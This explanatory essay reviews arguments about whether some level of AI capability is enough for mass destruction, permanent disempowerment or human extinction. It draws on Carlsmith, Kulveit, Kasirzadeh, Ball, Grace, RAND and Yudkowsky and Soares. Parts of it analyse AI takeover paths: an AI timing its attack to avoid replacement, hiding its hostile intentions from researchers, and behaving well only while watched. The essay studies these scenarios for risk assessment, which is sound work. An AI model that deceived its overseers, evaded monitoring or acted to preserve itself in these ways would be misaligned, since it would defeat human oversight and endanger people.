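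Averages also hide a difference that matters for catastrophe. Against weak defences, the advanced system takes 100 coins on half its turns and nothing on the rest, while the 700 simple systems take about 64 coins nearly every turn but almost never reach 100. The simple systems are therefore better for a thief who wants a steady income, but the advanced system is better for an attacker who has to win with one overwhelming strike before the defenders can respond.

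### People as the planners

Carlsmith's argument requires an AI that makes plans, understands what it could gain from power over people, and is very good at tasks that bring power. One reply points out that people already plan and understand power, so an AI only needs to be able to carry out their plans.

The reply adapts the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI that aims to make paperclips kills everyone because it can use their atoms. In the new version, the AI carries out tasks extraordinarily well but has no strategy of its own. A person who wants power breaks the plan into steps, decides what to do at critical moments, hides the operation and gets more machines to run the AI on. Everyone else ends up dead or permanently powerless, as in the original.

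The author's real-world example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The worm had no goals or understanding of politics, but people had spent years planning the attack and gathering intelligence for it.

If people can supply the strategy, AI could become dangerous sooner than Carlsmith's definition implies. How much sooner depends on how far AI's planning lags behind its other skills, a gap developers are trying hard to close by building AI agents.

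One objection is that this only restates the old worry about dual-use technology, which people can use for good or harm. The author replies that advanced AI has a broader range of uses than earlier examples, since one AI might help with scientific research, hacking and persuasion, while a bomb can only explode. People can also copy an AI at almost no cost, and it may keep getting more capable after governments have written rules for it.

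The breadth of AI's skills is the most important of these differences, because a plotter whose AI can do six jobs doesn't need to recruit six experts, any of whom might go to the police. The ease of copying a model matters only once someone has its files, because a developer that keeps them on its own servers can monitor users and cut them off. Even if the worry is entirely old, that doesn't support the claim that AI isn't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, since nuclear weapons raised the same worry and can kill hundreds of millions of people.

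A more serious difficulty is that a human planner has limited time, which the author concedes restricts how many systems one person can direct. Releasing a pathogen might take a few dozen important decisions, most of them made before anyone notices, whereas ruling the world would take thousands every day for as long as the regime lasted. The ruler would have to delegate these decisions either to people, who might rebel, or to AIs, which would then need the planning ability that human direction was supposed to replace. Human direction therefore reduces the ability an AI needs for mass destruction much more than the ability it needs for permanent disempowerment.

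### Gradual disempowerment

A catastrophe might not require any AI to attack people, with or without a human planner. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of the future because firms, governments and individuals keep choosing AI over other people.

Kulveit and colleagues start from why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that both depend on people's work, as well as on their votes and purchases. They note that about 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and that consumer spending, which depends largely on those wages, makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who are willing to follow orders.

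If AI does the work better or more cheaply than people, institutions lose much less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Competition makes restraint difficult. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals.

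Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. People can buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes. The state may also have automated police that never refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to get basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

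Critics doubt that people would let this happen. If AIs do what their owners want, the owners can tell them to stop. Shareholders would notice if their companies spent everything on projects that benefited no one, and a politician could presumably win an election by promising to end it. On this view, a few people might end up with nearly all the power, but humanity as a whole would not lose it.

A defender of the argument answers that control can become nominal. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend the money. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because people who wanted power for themselves took it from English kings, who didn't simply drift out of it. Charles I, for example, fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed.

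I think this is the best objection to gradual disempowerment, and it makes the version in which no human benefits much less likely. But most people could still be disempowered, because a handful of owners with automated factories and police would not need other people's labour or consent any more than a government of machines would.

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual catastrophe describe the feedback that worsens it and neglect the feedback that slows it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike partly over AI in 2023. He also doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower everyone, since Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

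These examples show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer still needs the strikers, so resistance has a much better chance early on. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest.

Some alignment researchers respond that future aligned AIs can deal with the problem, according to *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. That might work if people asked for the AIs' advice and followed it. But even if an AI warned a company that replacing its staff would eventually harm humanity, the company could go bankrupt if it held off while its competitors kept replacing theirs.

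This route doesn't require any single AI to be capable of mass destruction, though it may still need a threshold that measures something else. Kulveit and colleagues say the process requires neither a sudden jump in capability nor power-seeking AIs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies the AI competence involved in gradual loss of control as "variable".

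But the argument does require machines that can compete with people in "almost all societal functions", which takes a much broader range of abilities than helping someone make a pathogen. Whether machines can compete also depends partly on price. An AI accountant that makes slightly more mistakes than a human one but costs a hundredth as much may still get the job. The intelligence needed can therefore fall as computing gets cheaper. Machines would replace people one job at a time, so there may be no single moment when AI becomes intelligent enough, though people would keep some leverage as long as any essential work still required them.

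### Many small harms

Gradual disempowerment could happen in a peaceful and prosperous world. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a more violent route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The usual "decisive" hypothesis is that a powerful AI causes one abrupt catastrophe. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

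Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, governments spy on everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have restored the power and recovered. Instead, markets crash, people riot, distrustful governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

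A simple invented model illustrates the argument's assumptions. Suppose a society begins with 100 units of resilience, and any shock larger than its remaining resilience destroys it. Each year, AI-related harms remove 6 units and people restore 4. After 31 years, 38 units remain, so a shock of 40, which the society would have survived at the start, would now destroy it.

But suppose people respond more strongly as things get worse, and each year repair a fifth of the accumulated damage. Losses then level off at 30 units, where the 6 units repaired each year equal the new damage. Resilience therefore never falls below 70, and a shock of 40 never causes collapse. This example illustrates Jedlička's objection. Kasirzadeh expects the opposite, that accumulated damage will weaken society's ability to correct itself. Both patterns are plausible, and she acknowledges that researchers still need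 to build and test models of how these feedbacks interact.

She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect that a collapse would spread, but not that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, some quickly, and survivors of a much worse collapse could still have farms, books and tools.

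The "critical thresholds" in Kasirzadeh's account are limits on how much damage society can absorb, not levels of machine intelligence. Capability still matters, because the cyberattack she describes would take considerable skill and more capable AI can do more harm each year. But the danger doesn't begin at a fixed level of capability, because fairly weak AI could push a society past its limit if people failed to repair the damage, and much stronger AI might never do so if they repaired it fast enough.

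## Whether any level of intelligence would be enough

Dean Ball strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within ten years. But he thinks, in effect, that an AI's chance of taking over levels off near zero, with extra intelligence hardly raising it past some point.

Others have used chaos theory, economics and the difficulty of killing eight billion people to argue for similar limits. These are the strongest arguments against the sufficiency premise, because they don't depend on AI progress slowing down.

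### Rivers on a dry planet

Ball argues mainly against two claims he attributes to Yudkowsky. One is that a superintelligence could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of video of a falling apple. The other is that it could master molecular engineering almost overnight and use it to take over the world. Ball writes that he would support banning AI development if he believed the second claim. Much of their disagreement over policy therefore comes from a factual one about how far thinking can replace experiments.

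To show the limits of thinking, Ball imagines a planet with mountains but no water that will soon have an atmosphere and regular rain. Someone shows a superintelligent AI a map and asks exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no computation could produce the answer before the 50 years are up. He takes this idea, computational irreducibility, from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. It holds that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find out how they end is to wait. Ball thinks the problem can arise with any complex system, which for him includes every cell, animal, ecosystem and economy.

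Taken literally, this is too strong. Weather forecasters' computers simulate next week's weather in a few hours, far faster than the atmosphere produces it. But the forecasts are only approximate, and Ball's problem is hopeless because he asks for exact locations. An AI could live on the planet without knowing them by building on high ground, storing water, and digging channels to control where some of the rivers run.

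A reader of Ball's essay made a similar reply, citing *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI takes over through fairly ordinary politics, industrial construction and biological weapons, without vastly superhuman abilities.

### How far ahead anyone can see

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue more carefully for a limit on prediction. They define a superintelligence as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, restricted only by the laws of physics, so any limit on it also applies to every weaker system. They then look for tasks with a "low ceiling", which even this superintelligence could not do well.

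They find such tasks in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, the forecast stays useful for

t = d × log₂(E ÷ e)

days, where e is the error in the initial measurement and E is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Suppose the error doubles every day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then adds only about ten days to the forecast, and measuring a million times more precisely adds about twenty. Nobody can keep reducing e forever, because quantum mechanics sets a limit on precision. For real weather, Heninger and Johnson report that simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days.

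The human brain may be partly chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and they think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. They acknowledge that much about chaos in the whole brain remains unsolved. If they are right, it would be harder for an AI to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

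Readers replied that a sensible planner chooses plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. An expert pinball player, for instance, keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it. An agent can also steer a system without predicting far ahead, by checking the results often and making corrections. Human manipulators already steer other people this way without any theory of the brain.

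However, steering works only while the agent can keep intervening, and opponents can make corrections too. One reader suggested that if an AI had to keep nudging a person to maintain its influence, a nature retreat might be enough to end that influence. An AI that depended on constant contact with its human helpers would also be easier to catch.

Chaos is a small obstacle to mass destruction, because someone who only wants to do damage doesn't need to predict the details. An arsonist doesn't need to know which tree will burn first. Chaos is a larger obstacle to extinction, because a plan to kill everyone has to work everywhere. An arsonist who wanted to burn every tree in the world would have to worry about rain, rivers and firebreaks.

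### Knowledge that nobody can look up

Ball also separates intelligence from knowledge. He imagines Aristotle raising a baby in ancient Greece who will grow up to have an IQ of 300, 500 or 1,000. Ball doubts this child would invent all of modern science, because most interesting facts about the universe don't follow from first principles. People discover them through experiments, which take time and often money however clever the experimenters are.

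Other knowledge exists only inside organisations. No single employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, has all of the company's knowledge, and Ball thinks some of it cannot be written down. He credits the general point to the economist Friedrich Hayek.

The journalist Timothy Lee makes a similar argument about experiments in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Lee sees a tension between their claim that nobody, however clever, can predict the specific results of evolution and their guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. If living things are so hard to predict, he argues, even a superintelligence would have to test its designs, and testing is slow.

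Yudkowsky and Soares could partly answer this objection. An engineer who can't predict how a random heap of timber will bear weight can still design a sound bridge, because she uses only beams and joints whose strength she can calculate. A superintelligence might likewise restrict itself to biological designs whose behaviour it could predict. But nobody knows whether powerful designs of this kind exist, and an AI might need experiments to find out.

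The baby in ancient Greece is also a poor model of AI, since a new AI has already read much of what people have learned since Aristotle. It lacks trade secrets and unwritten know-how, but companies that use AI will give it some of both. It could also run its own experiments, and Ball himself supports automated laboratories that could run thousands of them in parallel. His argument is therefore much stronger against an overnight takeover than against one that takes ten years. But a slow plan would need buildings, supplies and money for its experiments, and somebody may ask what the experiments are for.

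### The odds of a long plan

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, says that his core argument rests on the limits of intelligence. But Ball says his confidence comes from a combination of obstacles, some of which would remain even for a perfect predictor. Taking over the world involves many steps that require capital, dealings with unpredictable systems, deliberately hidden information, and procedures with built-in human oversight.

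Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover requires ten steps, and that luck and missing information keep the chance of success at each step to at most 80 percent, however intelligent the AI is. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has at most an 11 percent chance of success. With twenty steps, the limit is about 1 percent. The risk curve would flatten at these limits even for a superintelligence.

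But if the AI can retry each failed step once, its chance of getting through each step rises to 96 percent, and its chance of completing all ten rises to about 66 percent. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a failure exposes the AI. Someone who is refused a loan can apply to another bank, but the leader of a failed coup rarely gets a second attempt. More intelligence could help an AI find a plan with fewer steps or make its failures look innocent.

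An AI would also begin with far fewer resources than its opponents. Lee argues in Understanding AI that chess is a misleading guide here, because both players start with equal pieces and a small difference in skill can decide the game. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but neither gained political power. It stayed with leaders such as Roosevelt and Churchill, who were less brilliant but controlled the resources.

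Simon Lermen replies to Ball that an AI only has to be smarter and better than people, not omnipotent or omniscient. He compares advanced AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should ask what it will be able to do in a year. In his analogy, the grown tiger is an AI that might be running laboratories, power grids, the media and the military, with a billion robots to do physical work. Ball describes a similar future, in which a version of Anthropic's model Claude is so embedded in American infrastructure that people can hardly picture life without it. In that world, people would already have taken many of the steps that the AI would otherwise have to take itself.

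Lermen makes a good case that the obstacles could shrink, but being "better than us" isn't enough. How much better the AI is and what it controls also matter. Ball told Wiblin that building AI into physical systems takes decades, because companies have to replace equipment and build new infrastructure. So Lermen and Ball disagree about what intelligence can do and about how soon people will give AI this much control.

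### Why clean water is hard to provide

The political scientist Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, argues that a shortage of intelligence doesn't hold back economic growth. In a presentation he describes, an engineer at an AI company said that AGI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like, but customers don't want to pay more for water, workers fear for their jobs, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also make money by reselling water. A superintelligence might understand these obstacles and still be unable to remove them.

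Most of these obstacles arise because people won't cooperate, so they make it hard to run a country but not to harm one. Someone who wants to cut off a city's water doesn't need the finance minister's approval or the customers' money. Patel's point about authority is limited in the same way.

Fukuyama also thinks AI is dangerous. In *Delegation and Destruction*, a June 2025 essay in Persuasion, he recalls that he used to wonder why people couldn't just switch off a machine that was running wild. He came to think the larger threat was "very real" because people will almost inevitably give AI agents more and more authority. An AI that already had authority over the water system could bypass many of the people whose objections he lists.

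### Geniuses, societies and corporations

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he benefits from what many generations of other people worked out and shared. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century, working on it. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than any person to match what a whole society can do.

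She also doubts that intelligence overwhelms other advantages. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but haven't defeated them in any sense, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. One reply, which also applies to Patel, is that humans are too similar in intelligence for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace disagrees. In chess, the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, while rough guesses put the gap between amateur play and random moves at 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach the world champion's level until 1997. This is some evidence that the human range is wide, though differences in chess skill also reflect years of practice.

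Grace herself gives the best reply to the comparison of Alice and Bob. She guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If those abilities made humans powerful, they could make AI powerful too. She adds that people might still refuse to give AIs the legal rights, wages and positions that people use to turn ability into influence.

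Grace is mostly discussing systems somewhat more capable than the best humans, so her list doesn't rule out that some higher level would be enough. She thinks that AIs with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations probably could take over. She also guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement above human performance, especially in competitive tasks, where success depends on being better than the opponent. This supports Lermen's view.

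Grace also objects that the usual argument for AI catastrophe would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that don't exactly match humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet people don't generally expect them to end the world. A proponent can answer that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders or report their employers to the police. That difference is real, but it means the case for catastrophe relies on more than intelligence. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

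### Could humans cause human extinction?

One objection to Ball is that his argument would also seem to show that humans could not cause human extinction. People can't predict complex systems perfectly either, and they also need capital and face oversight from other people. The objector considers this implication reason enough to reject the argument.

But it isn't obvious that humans could cause human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, says extinction can't be ruled out, which is a much weaker claim than that people could cause it deliberately. Ball could accept that no group of people, however clever, could kill everyone else. Humanity as a whole is also in a very different position from a hostile AI. People collectively own the capital and provide the oversight, so they might cause their own extinction by accident, without having to defeat anybody.

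The objection therefore fails for extinction, but it is stronger for mass destruction, since people with ordinary foresight and a state's resources have already overcome the same obstacles. The historical record is less helpful on takeover, because nobody has seized control of the world, although many people have seized control of a country.

Species have often driven others to extinction without being vastly more intelligent or intending to. Sailors and the animals they brought wiped out the dodo. But humans would be harder to wipe out, because they live almost everywhere and would organise against a threat, while dodos lived on one island and had no idea what was happening to them.

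### What RAND found

In a May 2025 report, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the sufficiency premise for extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

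RAND examined three ways AI might wipe out humanity. Its report's findings, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), differed for each.

| Route | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The team found no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction. |
| Pathogens | The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. |
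| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | This was a true extinction threat and might disprove the hypothesis, but it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. |

According to the report, an AI would need four things to create a true extinction threat by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key physical systems that computers control
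- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't detect it

The objective is part of line 3 of the argument, which is about whether an AI would act. Control of physical systems and independence from maintainers depend heavily on what people have built and connected. Only persuasion and deception depend mainly on intelligence, although a more intelligent AI might also be better at acquiring what it lacked. Axios lists similar abilities that AI would have to improve before doomsday became possible, including long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems.

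RAND's findings therefore suggest that extinction would be very hard to cause, but not that it would be impossible at every level of intelligence. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. RAND's hypothesis was also easy to defend, because a scenario could be quite likely to work and still not be "conclusively" a threat.

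Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Such a disease would kill about eight billion people without causing extinction.

### Control before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND left out the most important route. It argues that an AI could take control first, rather than killing everyone directly, and then have as long as it liked to cause extinction by any method it chose. In the comments, a reader defended RAND's decision to study only techniques that could kill everyone, and complained that the critics had not offered a concrete example.

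To show that taking control can require few deaths, the Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands then surrendered.

The Rotterdam example makes control look easier than it is. The Dutch surrendered to a large army that had already invaded, and the bombing persuaded them that further resistance was useless. An AI would need a comparable force, or a convincing threat of one. The occupation also ended after five years, when other armies defeated Germany, so it doesn't meet the definition of disempowerment, which requires a permanent loss of control.

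Still, the Observatory has found a gap in the study. Isolated survivors are much less of an obstacle to an AI that rules the world and can search for them for centuries than to one that has to kill them during a single attack. If an AI could take and keep control, RAND's strongest reason for doubting extinction would be much weaker. The main difficulty would then be taking and keeping control, which Ball and Fukuyama consider very hard.

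### An AI that has to outlive its victims

Computers need electricity, repairs and replacement parts, and at present people provide all of them. The RAND report, as The Sociable quotes it, says that if an AI killed enough people, the infrastructure it depends on would almost certainly shut down.

The futurist Alexey Turchin builds on this dependence in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He argues that an AI that wants to rule a world without humans needs machines that can do everything it relies on people to do. An AI that doesn't care about its own survival doesn't need such machines, because it could kill everyone and be destroyed along with them. An AI that rules over people and keeps them working doesn't need the machines either.

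For an AI that wants to get rid of people and carry on, the level of capability required is therefore the higher of two:

T = max(level needed to kill everyone, level needed to replace everyone's labour)

Replacing human labour may well be the harder task. Ball's point about TSMC applies especially here, because an AI would eventually have to make its own chips to keep running. It would need the chip makers' unwritten knowledge, the machines in their factories, and the mines and chemical plants that supply them.

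To show that this doesn't require godlike intelligence, Turchin imagines a world in which neither nanotechnology nor an AI with an IQ above 1,000 is possible. There, an AI first takes power in one country with human help and rules through puppets. It then builds a robotic economy in that country before attacking everyone else. Turchin admits that this economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, that chip factories would be the main difficulty, and that hiding it all could be hard. He guesses that building it might take around a year, which looks very optimistic beside Ball's estimate of decades. During that time, other countries could notice and attack.

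People might do much of the building themselves, however, because robots that replace human labour are useful. One RAND publication warns that a software update may someday be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Participants in a later RAND exercise considered an AI that controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. If companies automate everything from mines to chip factories for ordinary commercial reasons, an AI would need the skill to take over this infrastructure but not to create it. Ball is sceptical that AI will automate the whole economy. If he is right, an AI that killed everyone would probably not survive for long, so a self-interested AI would have a good reason not to try.

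### Different limits for different outcomes

The case for a low limit on what intelligence alone can do is strongest for extinction. Killing everyone requires reaching people who are hiding, and an AI would also have to replace human labour to keep running afterwards. An AI could therefore be far more intelligent than any person and still be unable to cause extinction until it controlled a great deal of machinery, though this doesn't prove that no level of intelligence would be enough.

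How well Ball's argument applies to disempowerment depends largely on what the AI starts with. An AI with only an internet connection would have to overcome all of his obstacles while opponents tried to stop it, and he has good reasons to doubt that it could do so quickly. But his argument has little force against gradual disempowerment. This wouldn't require an AI to predict systems as complex as a planet's rivers, because firms and governments would supply the capital, share their knowledge, and remove human oversight themselves because it saves money.

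The arguments are weakest at ruling out mass destruction, because an AI could cause it without winning a war, running an economy or outliving its victims. An attempt could still fail because of particular defences, rather than a general limit on intelligence. Ball himself accepts that malicious use of AI could be catastrophic.

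## Which system would first be capable, and whether weaker ones would give warning

Suppose some level of AI capability is enough for mass destruction, and developers keep building stronger systems until one reaches it. That first system might barely reach the level or far exceed it. If it barely reaches it, bad luck or a prepared defender could stop it, and slightly weaker systems may already have tried and failed where people could see.

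### The first capable system may be barely capable

A post on an AI safety forum argues that the first AI that can destroy humanity will be barely able to, and that it will act before anyone has built a superintelligence. The argument is by analogy with an old idea that humans are nearly the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation. Evolution had been producing brainier animals for a very long time, and the first species that could build a civilisation did so long before evolution would have produced anything much cleverer.

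The argument needs two assumptions:

1. The first system to reach the necessary level brings about the outcome, however narrowly it reached that level.
2. More intelligence is harder to produce than less, so weaker systems come first.

Neither assumption establishes how intelligent a system must be to cause mass destruction. The post's writer doesn't claim to know this level, but expects it to fall as people give machines more control. The post's example is a trillion-dollar market crash that fairly simple trading programs caused by accident, though that is far less severe than the deaths of millions of people.

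The first assumption fits human misuse better than it fits an AI with plans of its own. If a hundred groups want to start an epidemic, some of them will probably try each new model as soon as they can get it, so somebody will use the first one that is good enough. An AI acting for itself could wait for a better time, even after it became capable.

### Overshoot

Evolution tries many nearly identical designs, but AI developers take much larger steps. One commenter on the post pointed out that nobody trained a model 90 percent as big as GPT-3 before OpenAI trained GPT-3. If each training run costs a fortune, training a model 1 percent bigger than the last one wastes money. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, adds that a bigger brain requires a wider birth canal, which eventually makes it harder to walk on two legs. But developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as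 much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

Larger steps between successive models make it more likely that the first capable system will be well above the bar. Suppose the bar is at 100 on the invented scale used earlier. A developer whose models improve by 2 points at a time might build models at 97, 99 and 101, so its first capable model would overshoot by 1 point. A developer whose models improve by 30 points at a time might go from 65 to 95 to 125 and overshoot by 25. If the bar is equally likely to lie anywhere between two successive models, the average overshoot is half a step.

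| Step between models | Average overshoot | Largest overshoot | Models in the 20 points below the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | just under 2 | 10 |
| 10 points | 5 | just under 10 | 2 |
| 30 points | 15 | just under 30 | 1 at most |

The last column matters for warnings because a developer that takes large steps may never build a system that is nearly capable, so there may be no failed attempt to learn from. But a large step in computing power isn't necessarily a large step in capability. Under the second assumption, that more intelligence is much harder to produce, doubling a model's size might add only a point or two.

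Self-improvement could also cause overshoot. The same commenter thinks an AI would need roughly the skill of a smart AI expert to make itself a little smarter, and more than that to destroy humanity. An AI that reached the lower level could then improve itself past the higher one. The commenter compares this to a pile of uranium. Chain reactions die out in a pile that is too small but grow very quickly once it is big enough, so the first pile to give off a lethal dose of radiation can give off many.

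Yudkowsky made a similar comparison, to a nuclear pile, in a debate that Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). If each neutron in the pile releases 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron leads to an average of about 0.00005 neutrons after ten thousand rounds. If each releases 1.001, the average is about 22,000. An increase of 0.002 in the release rate makes the final number hundreds of millions of times larger.

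Alexander doubts the comparison fits, because neutrons disappear but an AI doesn't forget its last improvement. Any AI that can keep improving itself will therefore make progress eventually, and the important question is how long each improvement takes. He imagines Elon Musk with a computer for a brain, spending all his time trying to upgrade it. If the first extra IQ point takes Musk a year, the second might take longer, because he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter.

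So the size of the overshoot depends on how fast the AI improves itself and how fast it could destroy the world. In the commenter's example, an AI is smart enough to destroy the world in a year. After a day of self-improvement it could do it in a week, and after another day, in an hour. Such an AI would be far more capable than it needed to be by the time it did any damage. If self-improvement took years or soon stalled, the AI might act while it was still barely capable.

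Finally, an AI might deliberately wait until it is more likely to succeed. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a 99 percent chance of defeating humanity today and a 1 percent chance that people catch and destroy it. After another week of improving itself, its chance of failure would be 0.0001 percent. Let h be the chance that something stops it during that week. Its chance of success is 0.99 if it acts now and (1 − h) × 0.999999 if it waits, so it does better to wait if h is below about 1 percent.

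Waiting is therefore a good strategy only for an AI that believes it is safe. If a developer replaces its models about every three months, on dates the AI can't predict, the AI has a nearly 8 percent chance of being replaced in any given week. An AI that cared about surviving would do better to attack now, unless it expected its replacement to share its goals.

### The bullseye argument

A sceptical blogger who works as a computational physicist thinks that many systems would attack too early. The usual argument for doom pictures safe goals as a small target that developers will probably miss. The physicist adds a second small target, the ability to defeat all of humanity. There are already eight billion general intelligences that can't do it, namely people. Each AI may hit or miss either target, which gives four possibilities:

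| | Cannot defeat humanity | Can defeat humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not want to** | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| **Wants to** | Warning shot | Human extinction |

The physicist expects a long "warning shot" period in which hostile AIs attack but fail. All complex software has bugs and all animals have mental flaws, so an AI will probably have flaws too, especially at tasks its developers never trained it for, such as taking over the world. It might also be overconfident, or attack early because it expects a stronger rival to appear soon. Each failure would teach people how AIs attack, making the next attempt harder. It would also bring more money and urgency to safety research, making the next AI less likely to be hostile.

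In one of the physicist's stories, each AI starts with a one in a million chance of being friendly and a one in a billion chance of being able to take over. Nearly all are hostile but unable to take over, and enough of them rebel to cause panic. After governments and companies react, each AI in the next generation has a one in a thousand chance of being friendly. Its chance of being able to take over is still one in a billion, because closer monitoring cancels out its greater power. A generation later, half of the AIs are friendly, and people use them to guard against the rest. The physicist doesn't claim that this particular story is likely.

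A reader objected that if one AI doesn't destroy the world, people will build a more capable one. The physicist replied that the events in between affect the outcome. If a rogue AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, the next one would face new laws, better security and perhaps a thousand equally powerful AIs on the human side.

This is a good reply if the failures are frequent and people learn from them. But the story's odds assume that each AI succeeds or fails independently, whereas copies of one model will mostly succeed or fail together. The number of warnings therefore depends largely on how many different models developers build just below the level that is enough for mass destruction.

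If each such model has an independent 10 percent chance of making an attempt that people notice, ten models give a 65 percent chance of at least one warning (1 − 0.9^10), compared with 10 percent for one model. In the table of step sizes, a developer moving 2 points at a time would build ten models in the last 20 points, while one moving 30 points at a time would build one at most. The bullseye argument and the "barely capable" argument are therefore both strongest when progress comes in small steps.

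### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

Even many warnings might not teach people what they need to know. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, divides AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone and the time after. Researchers need methods that work in the second period but can safely test them only in the first.

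They compare this to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of your country. You could first make him a mock dictator of your town. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still overpower him, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it had a chance to take over, but this would only test AIs that weren't smart enough to see through the trick.

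A large body of evidence can also mislead. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Newton's physics, which made very accurate predictions for everything people could test but fails at speeds close to that of light. The only clues were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a reply to the book, objects that AI has no sharp before and after, because capabilities have grown continuously and different skills pass human level at different times. There would be a long series of AI systems, with early ones working as interns and later ones running a town, then a province. For people to get no useful warning, every system would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The reviewer thinks people would see increasingly large failures, though they might explain them away.

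A commenter on the review replied, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." This is true, but it doesn't show that generalising would fail. Engineers can usually rely on tests of smaller loads when they open a bridge, because they understand how steel behaves as the load grows. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody has a comparable theory of AI minds.

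Another commenter on the review says gradual progress would help much less if hostile AIs could reliably hide their intentions at a much lower level of capability than they needed to take over. Suppose that, on the invented scale, they can hide from 80 upwards and take over from 100. Researchers could then catch and study only hostile AIs below 80, which might differ in important ways from those able to take over. Smaller steps wouldn't solve this, because if models improved by 2 points at a time, developers would build ten hostile models between 80 and 100 and notice nothing wrong with any of them.

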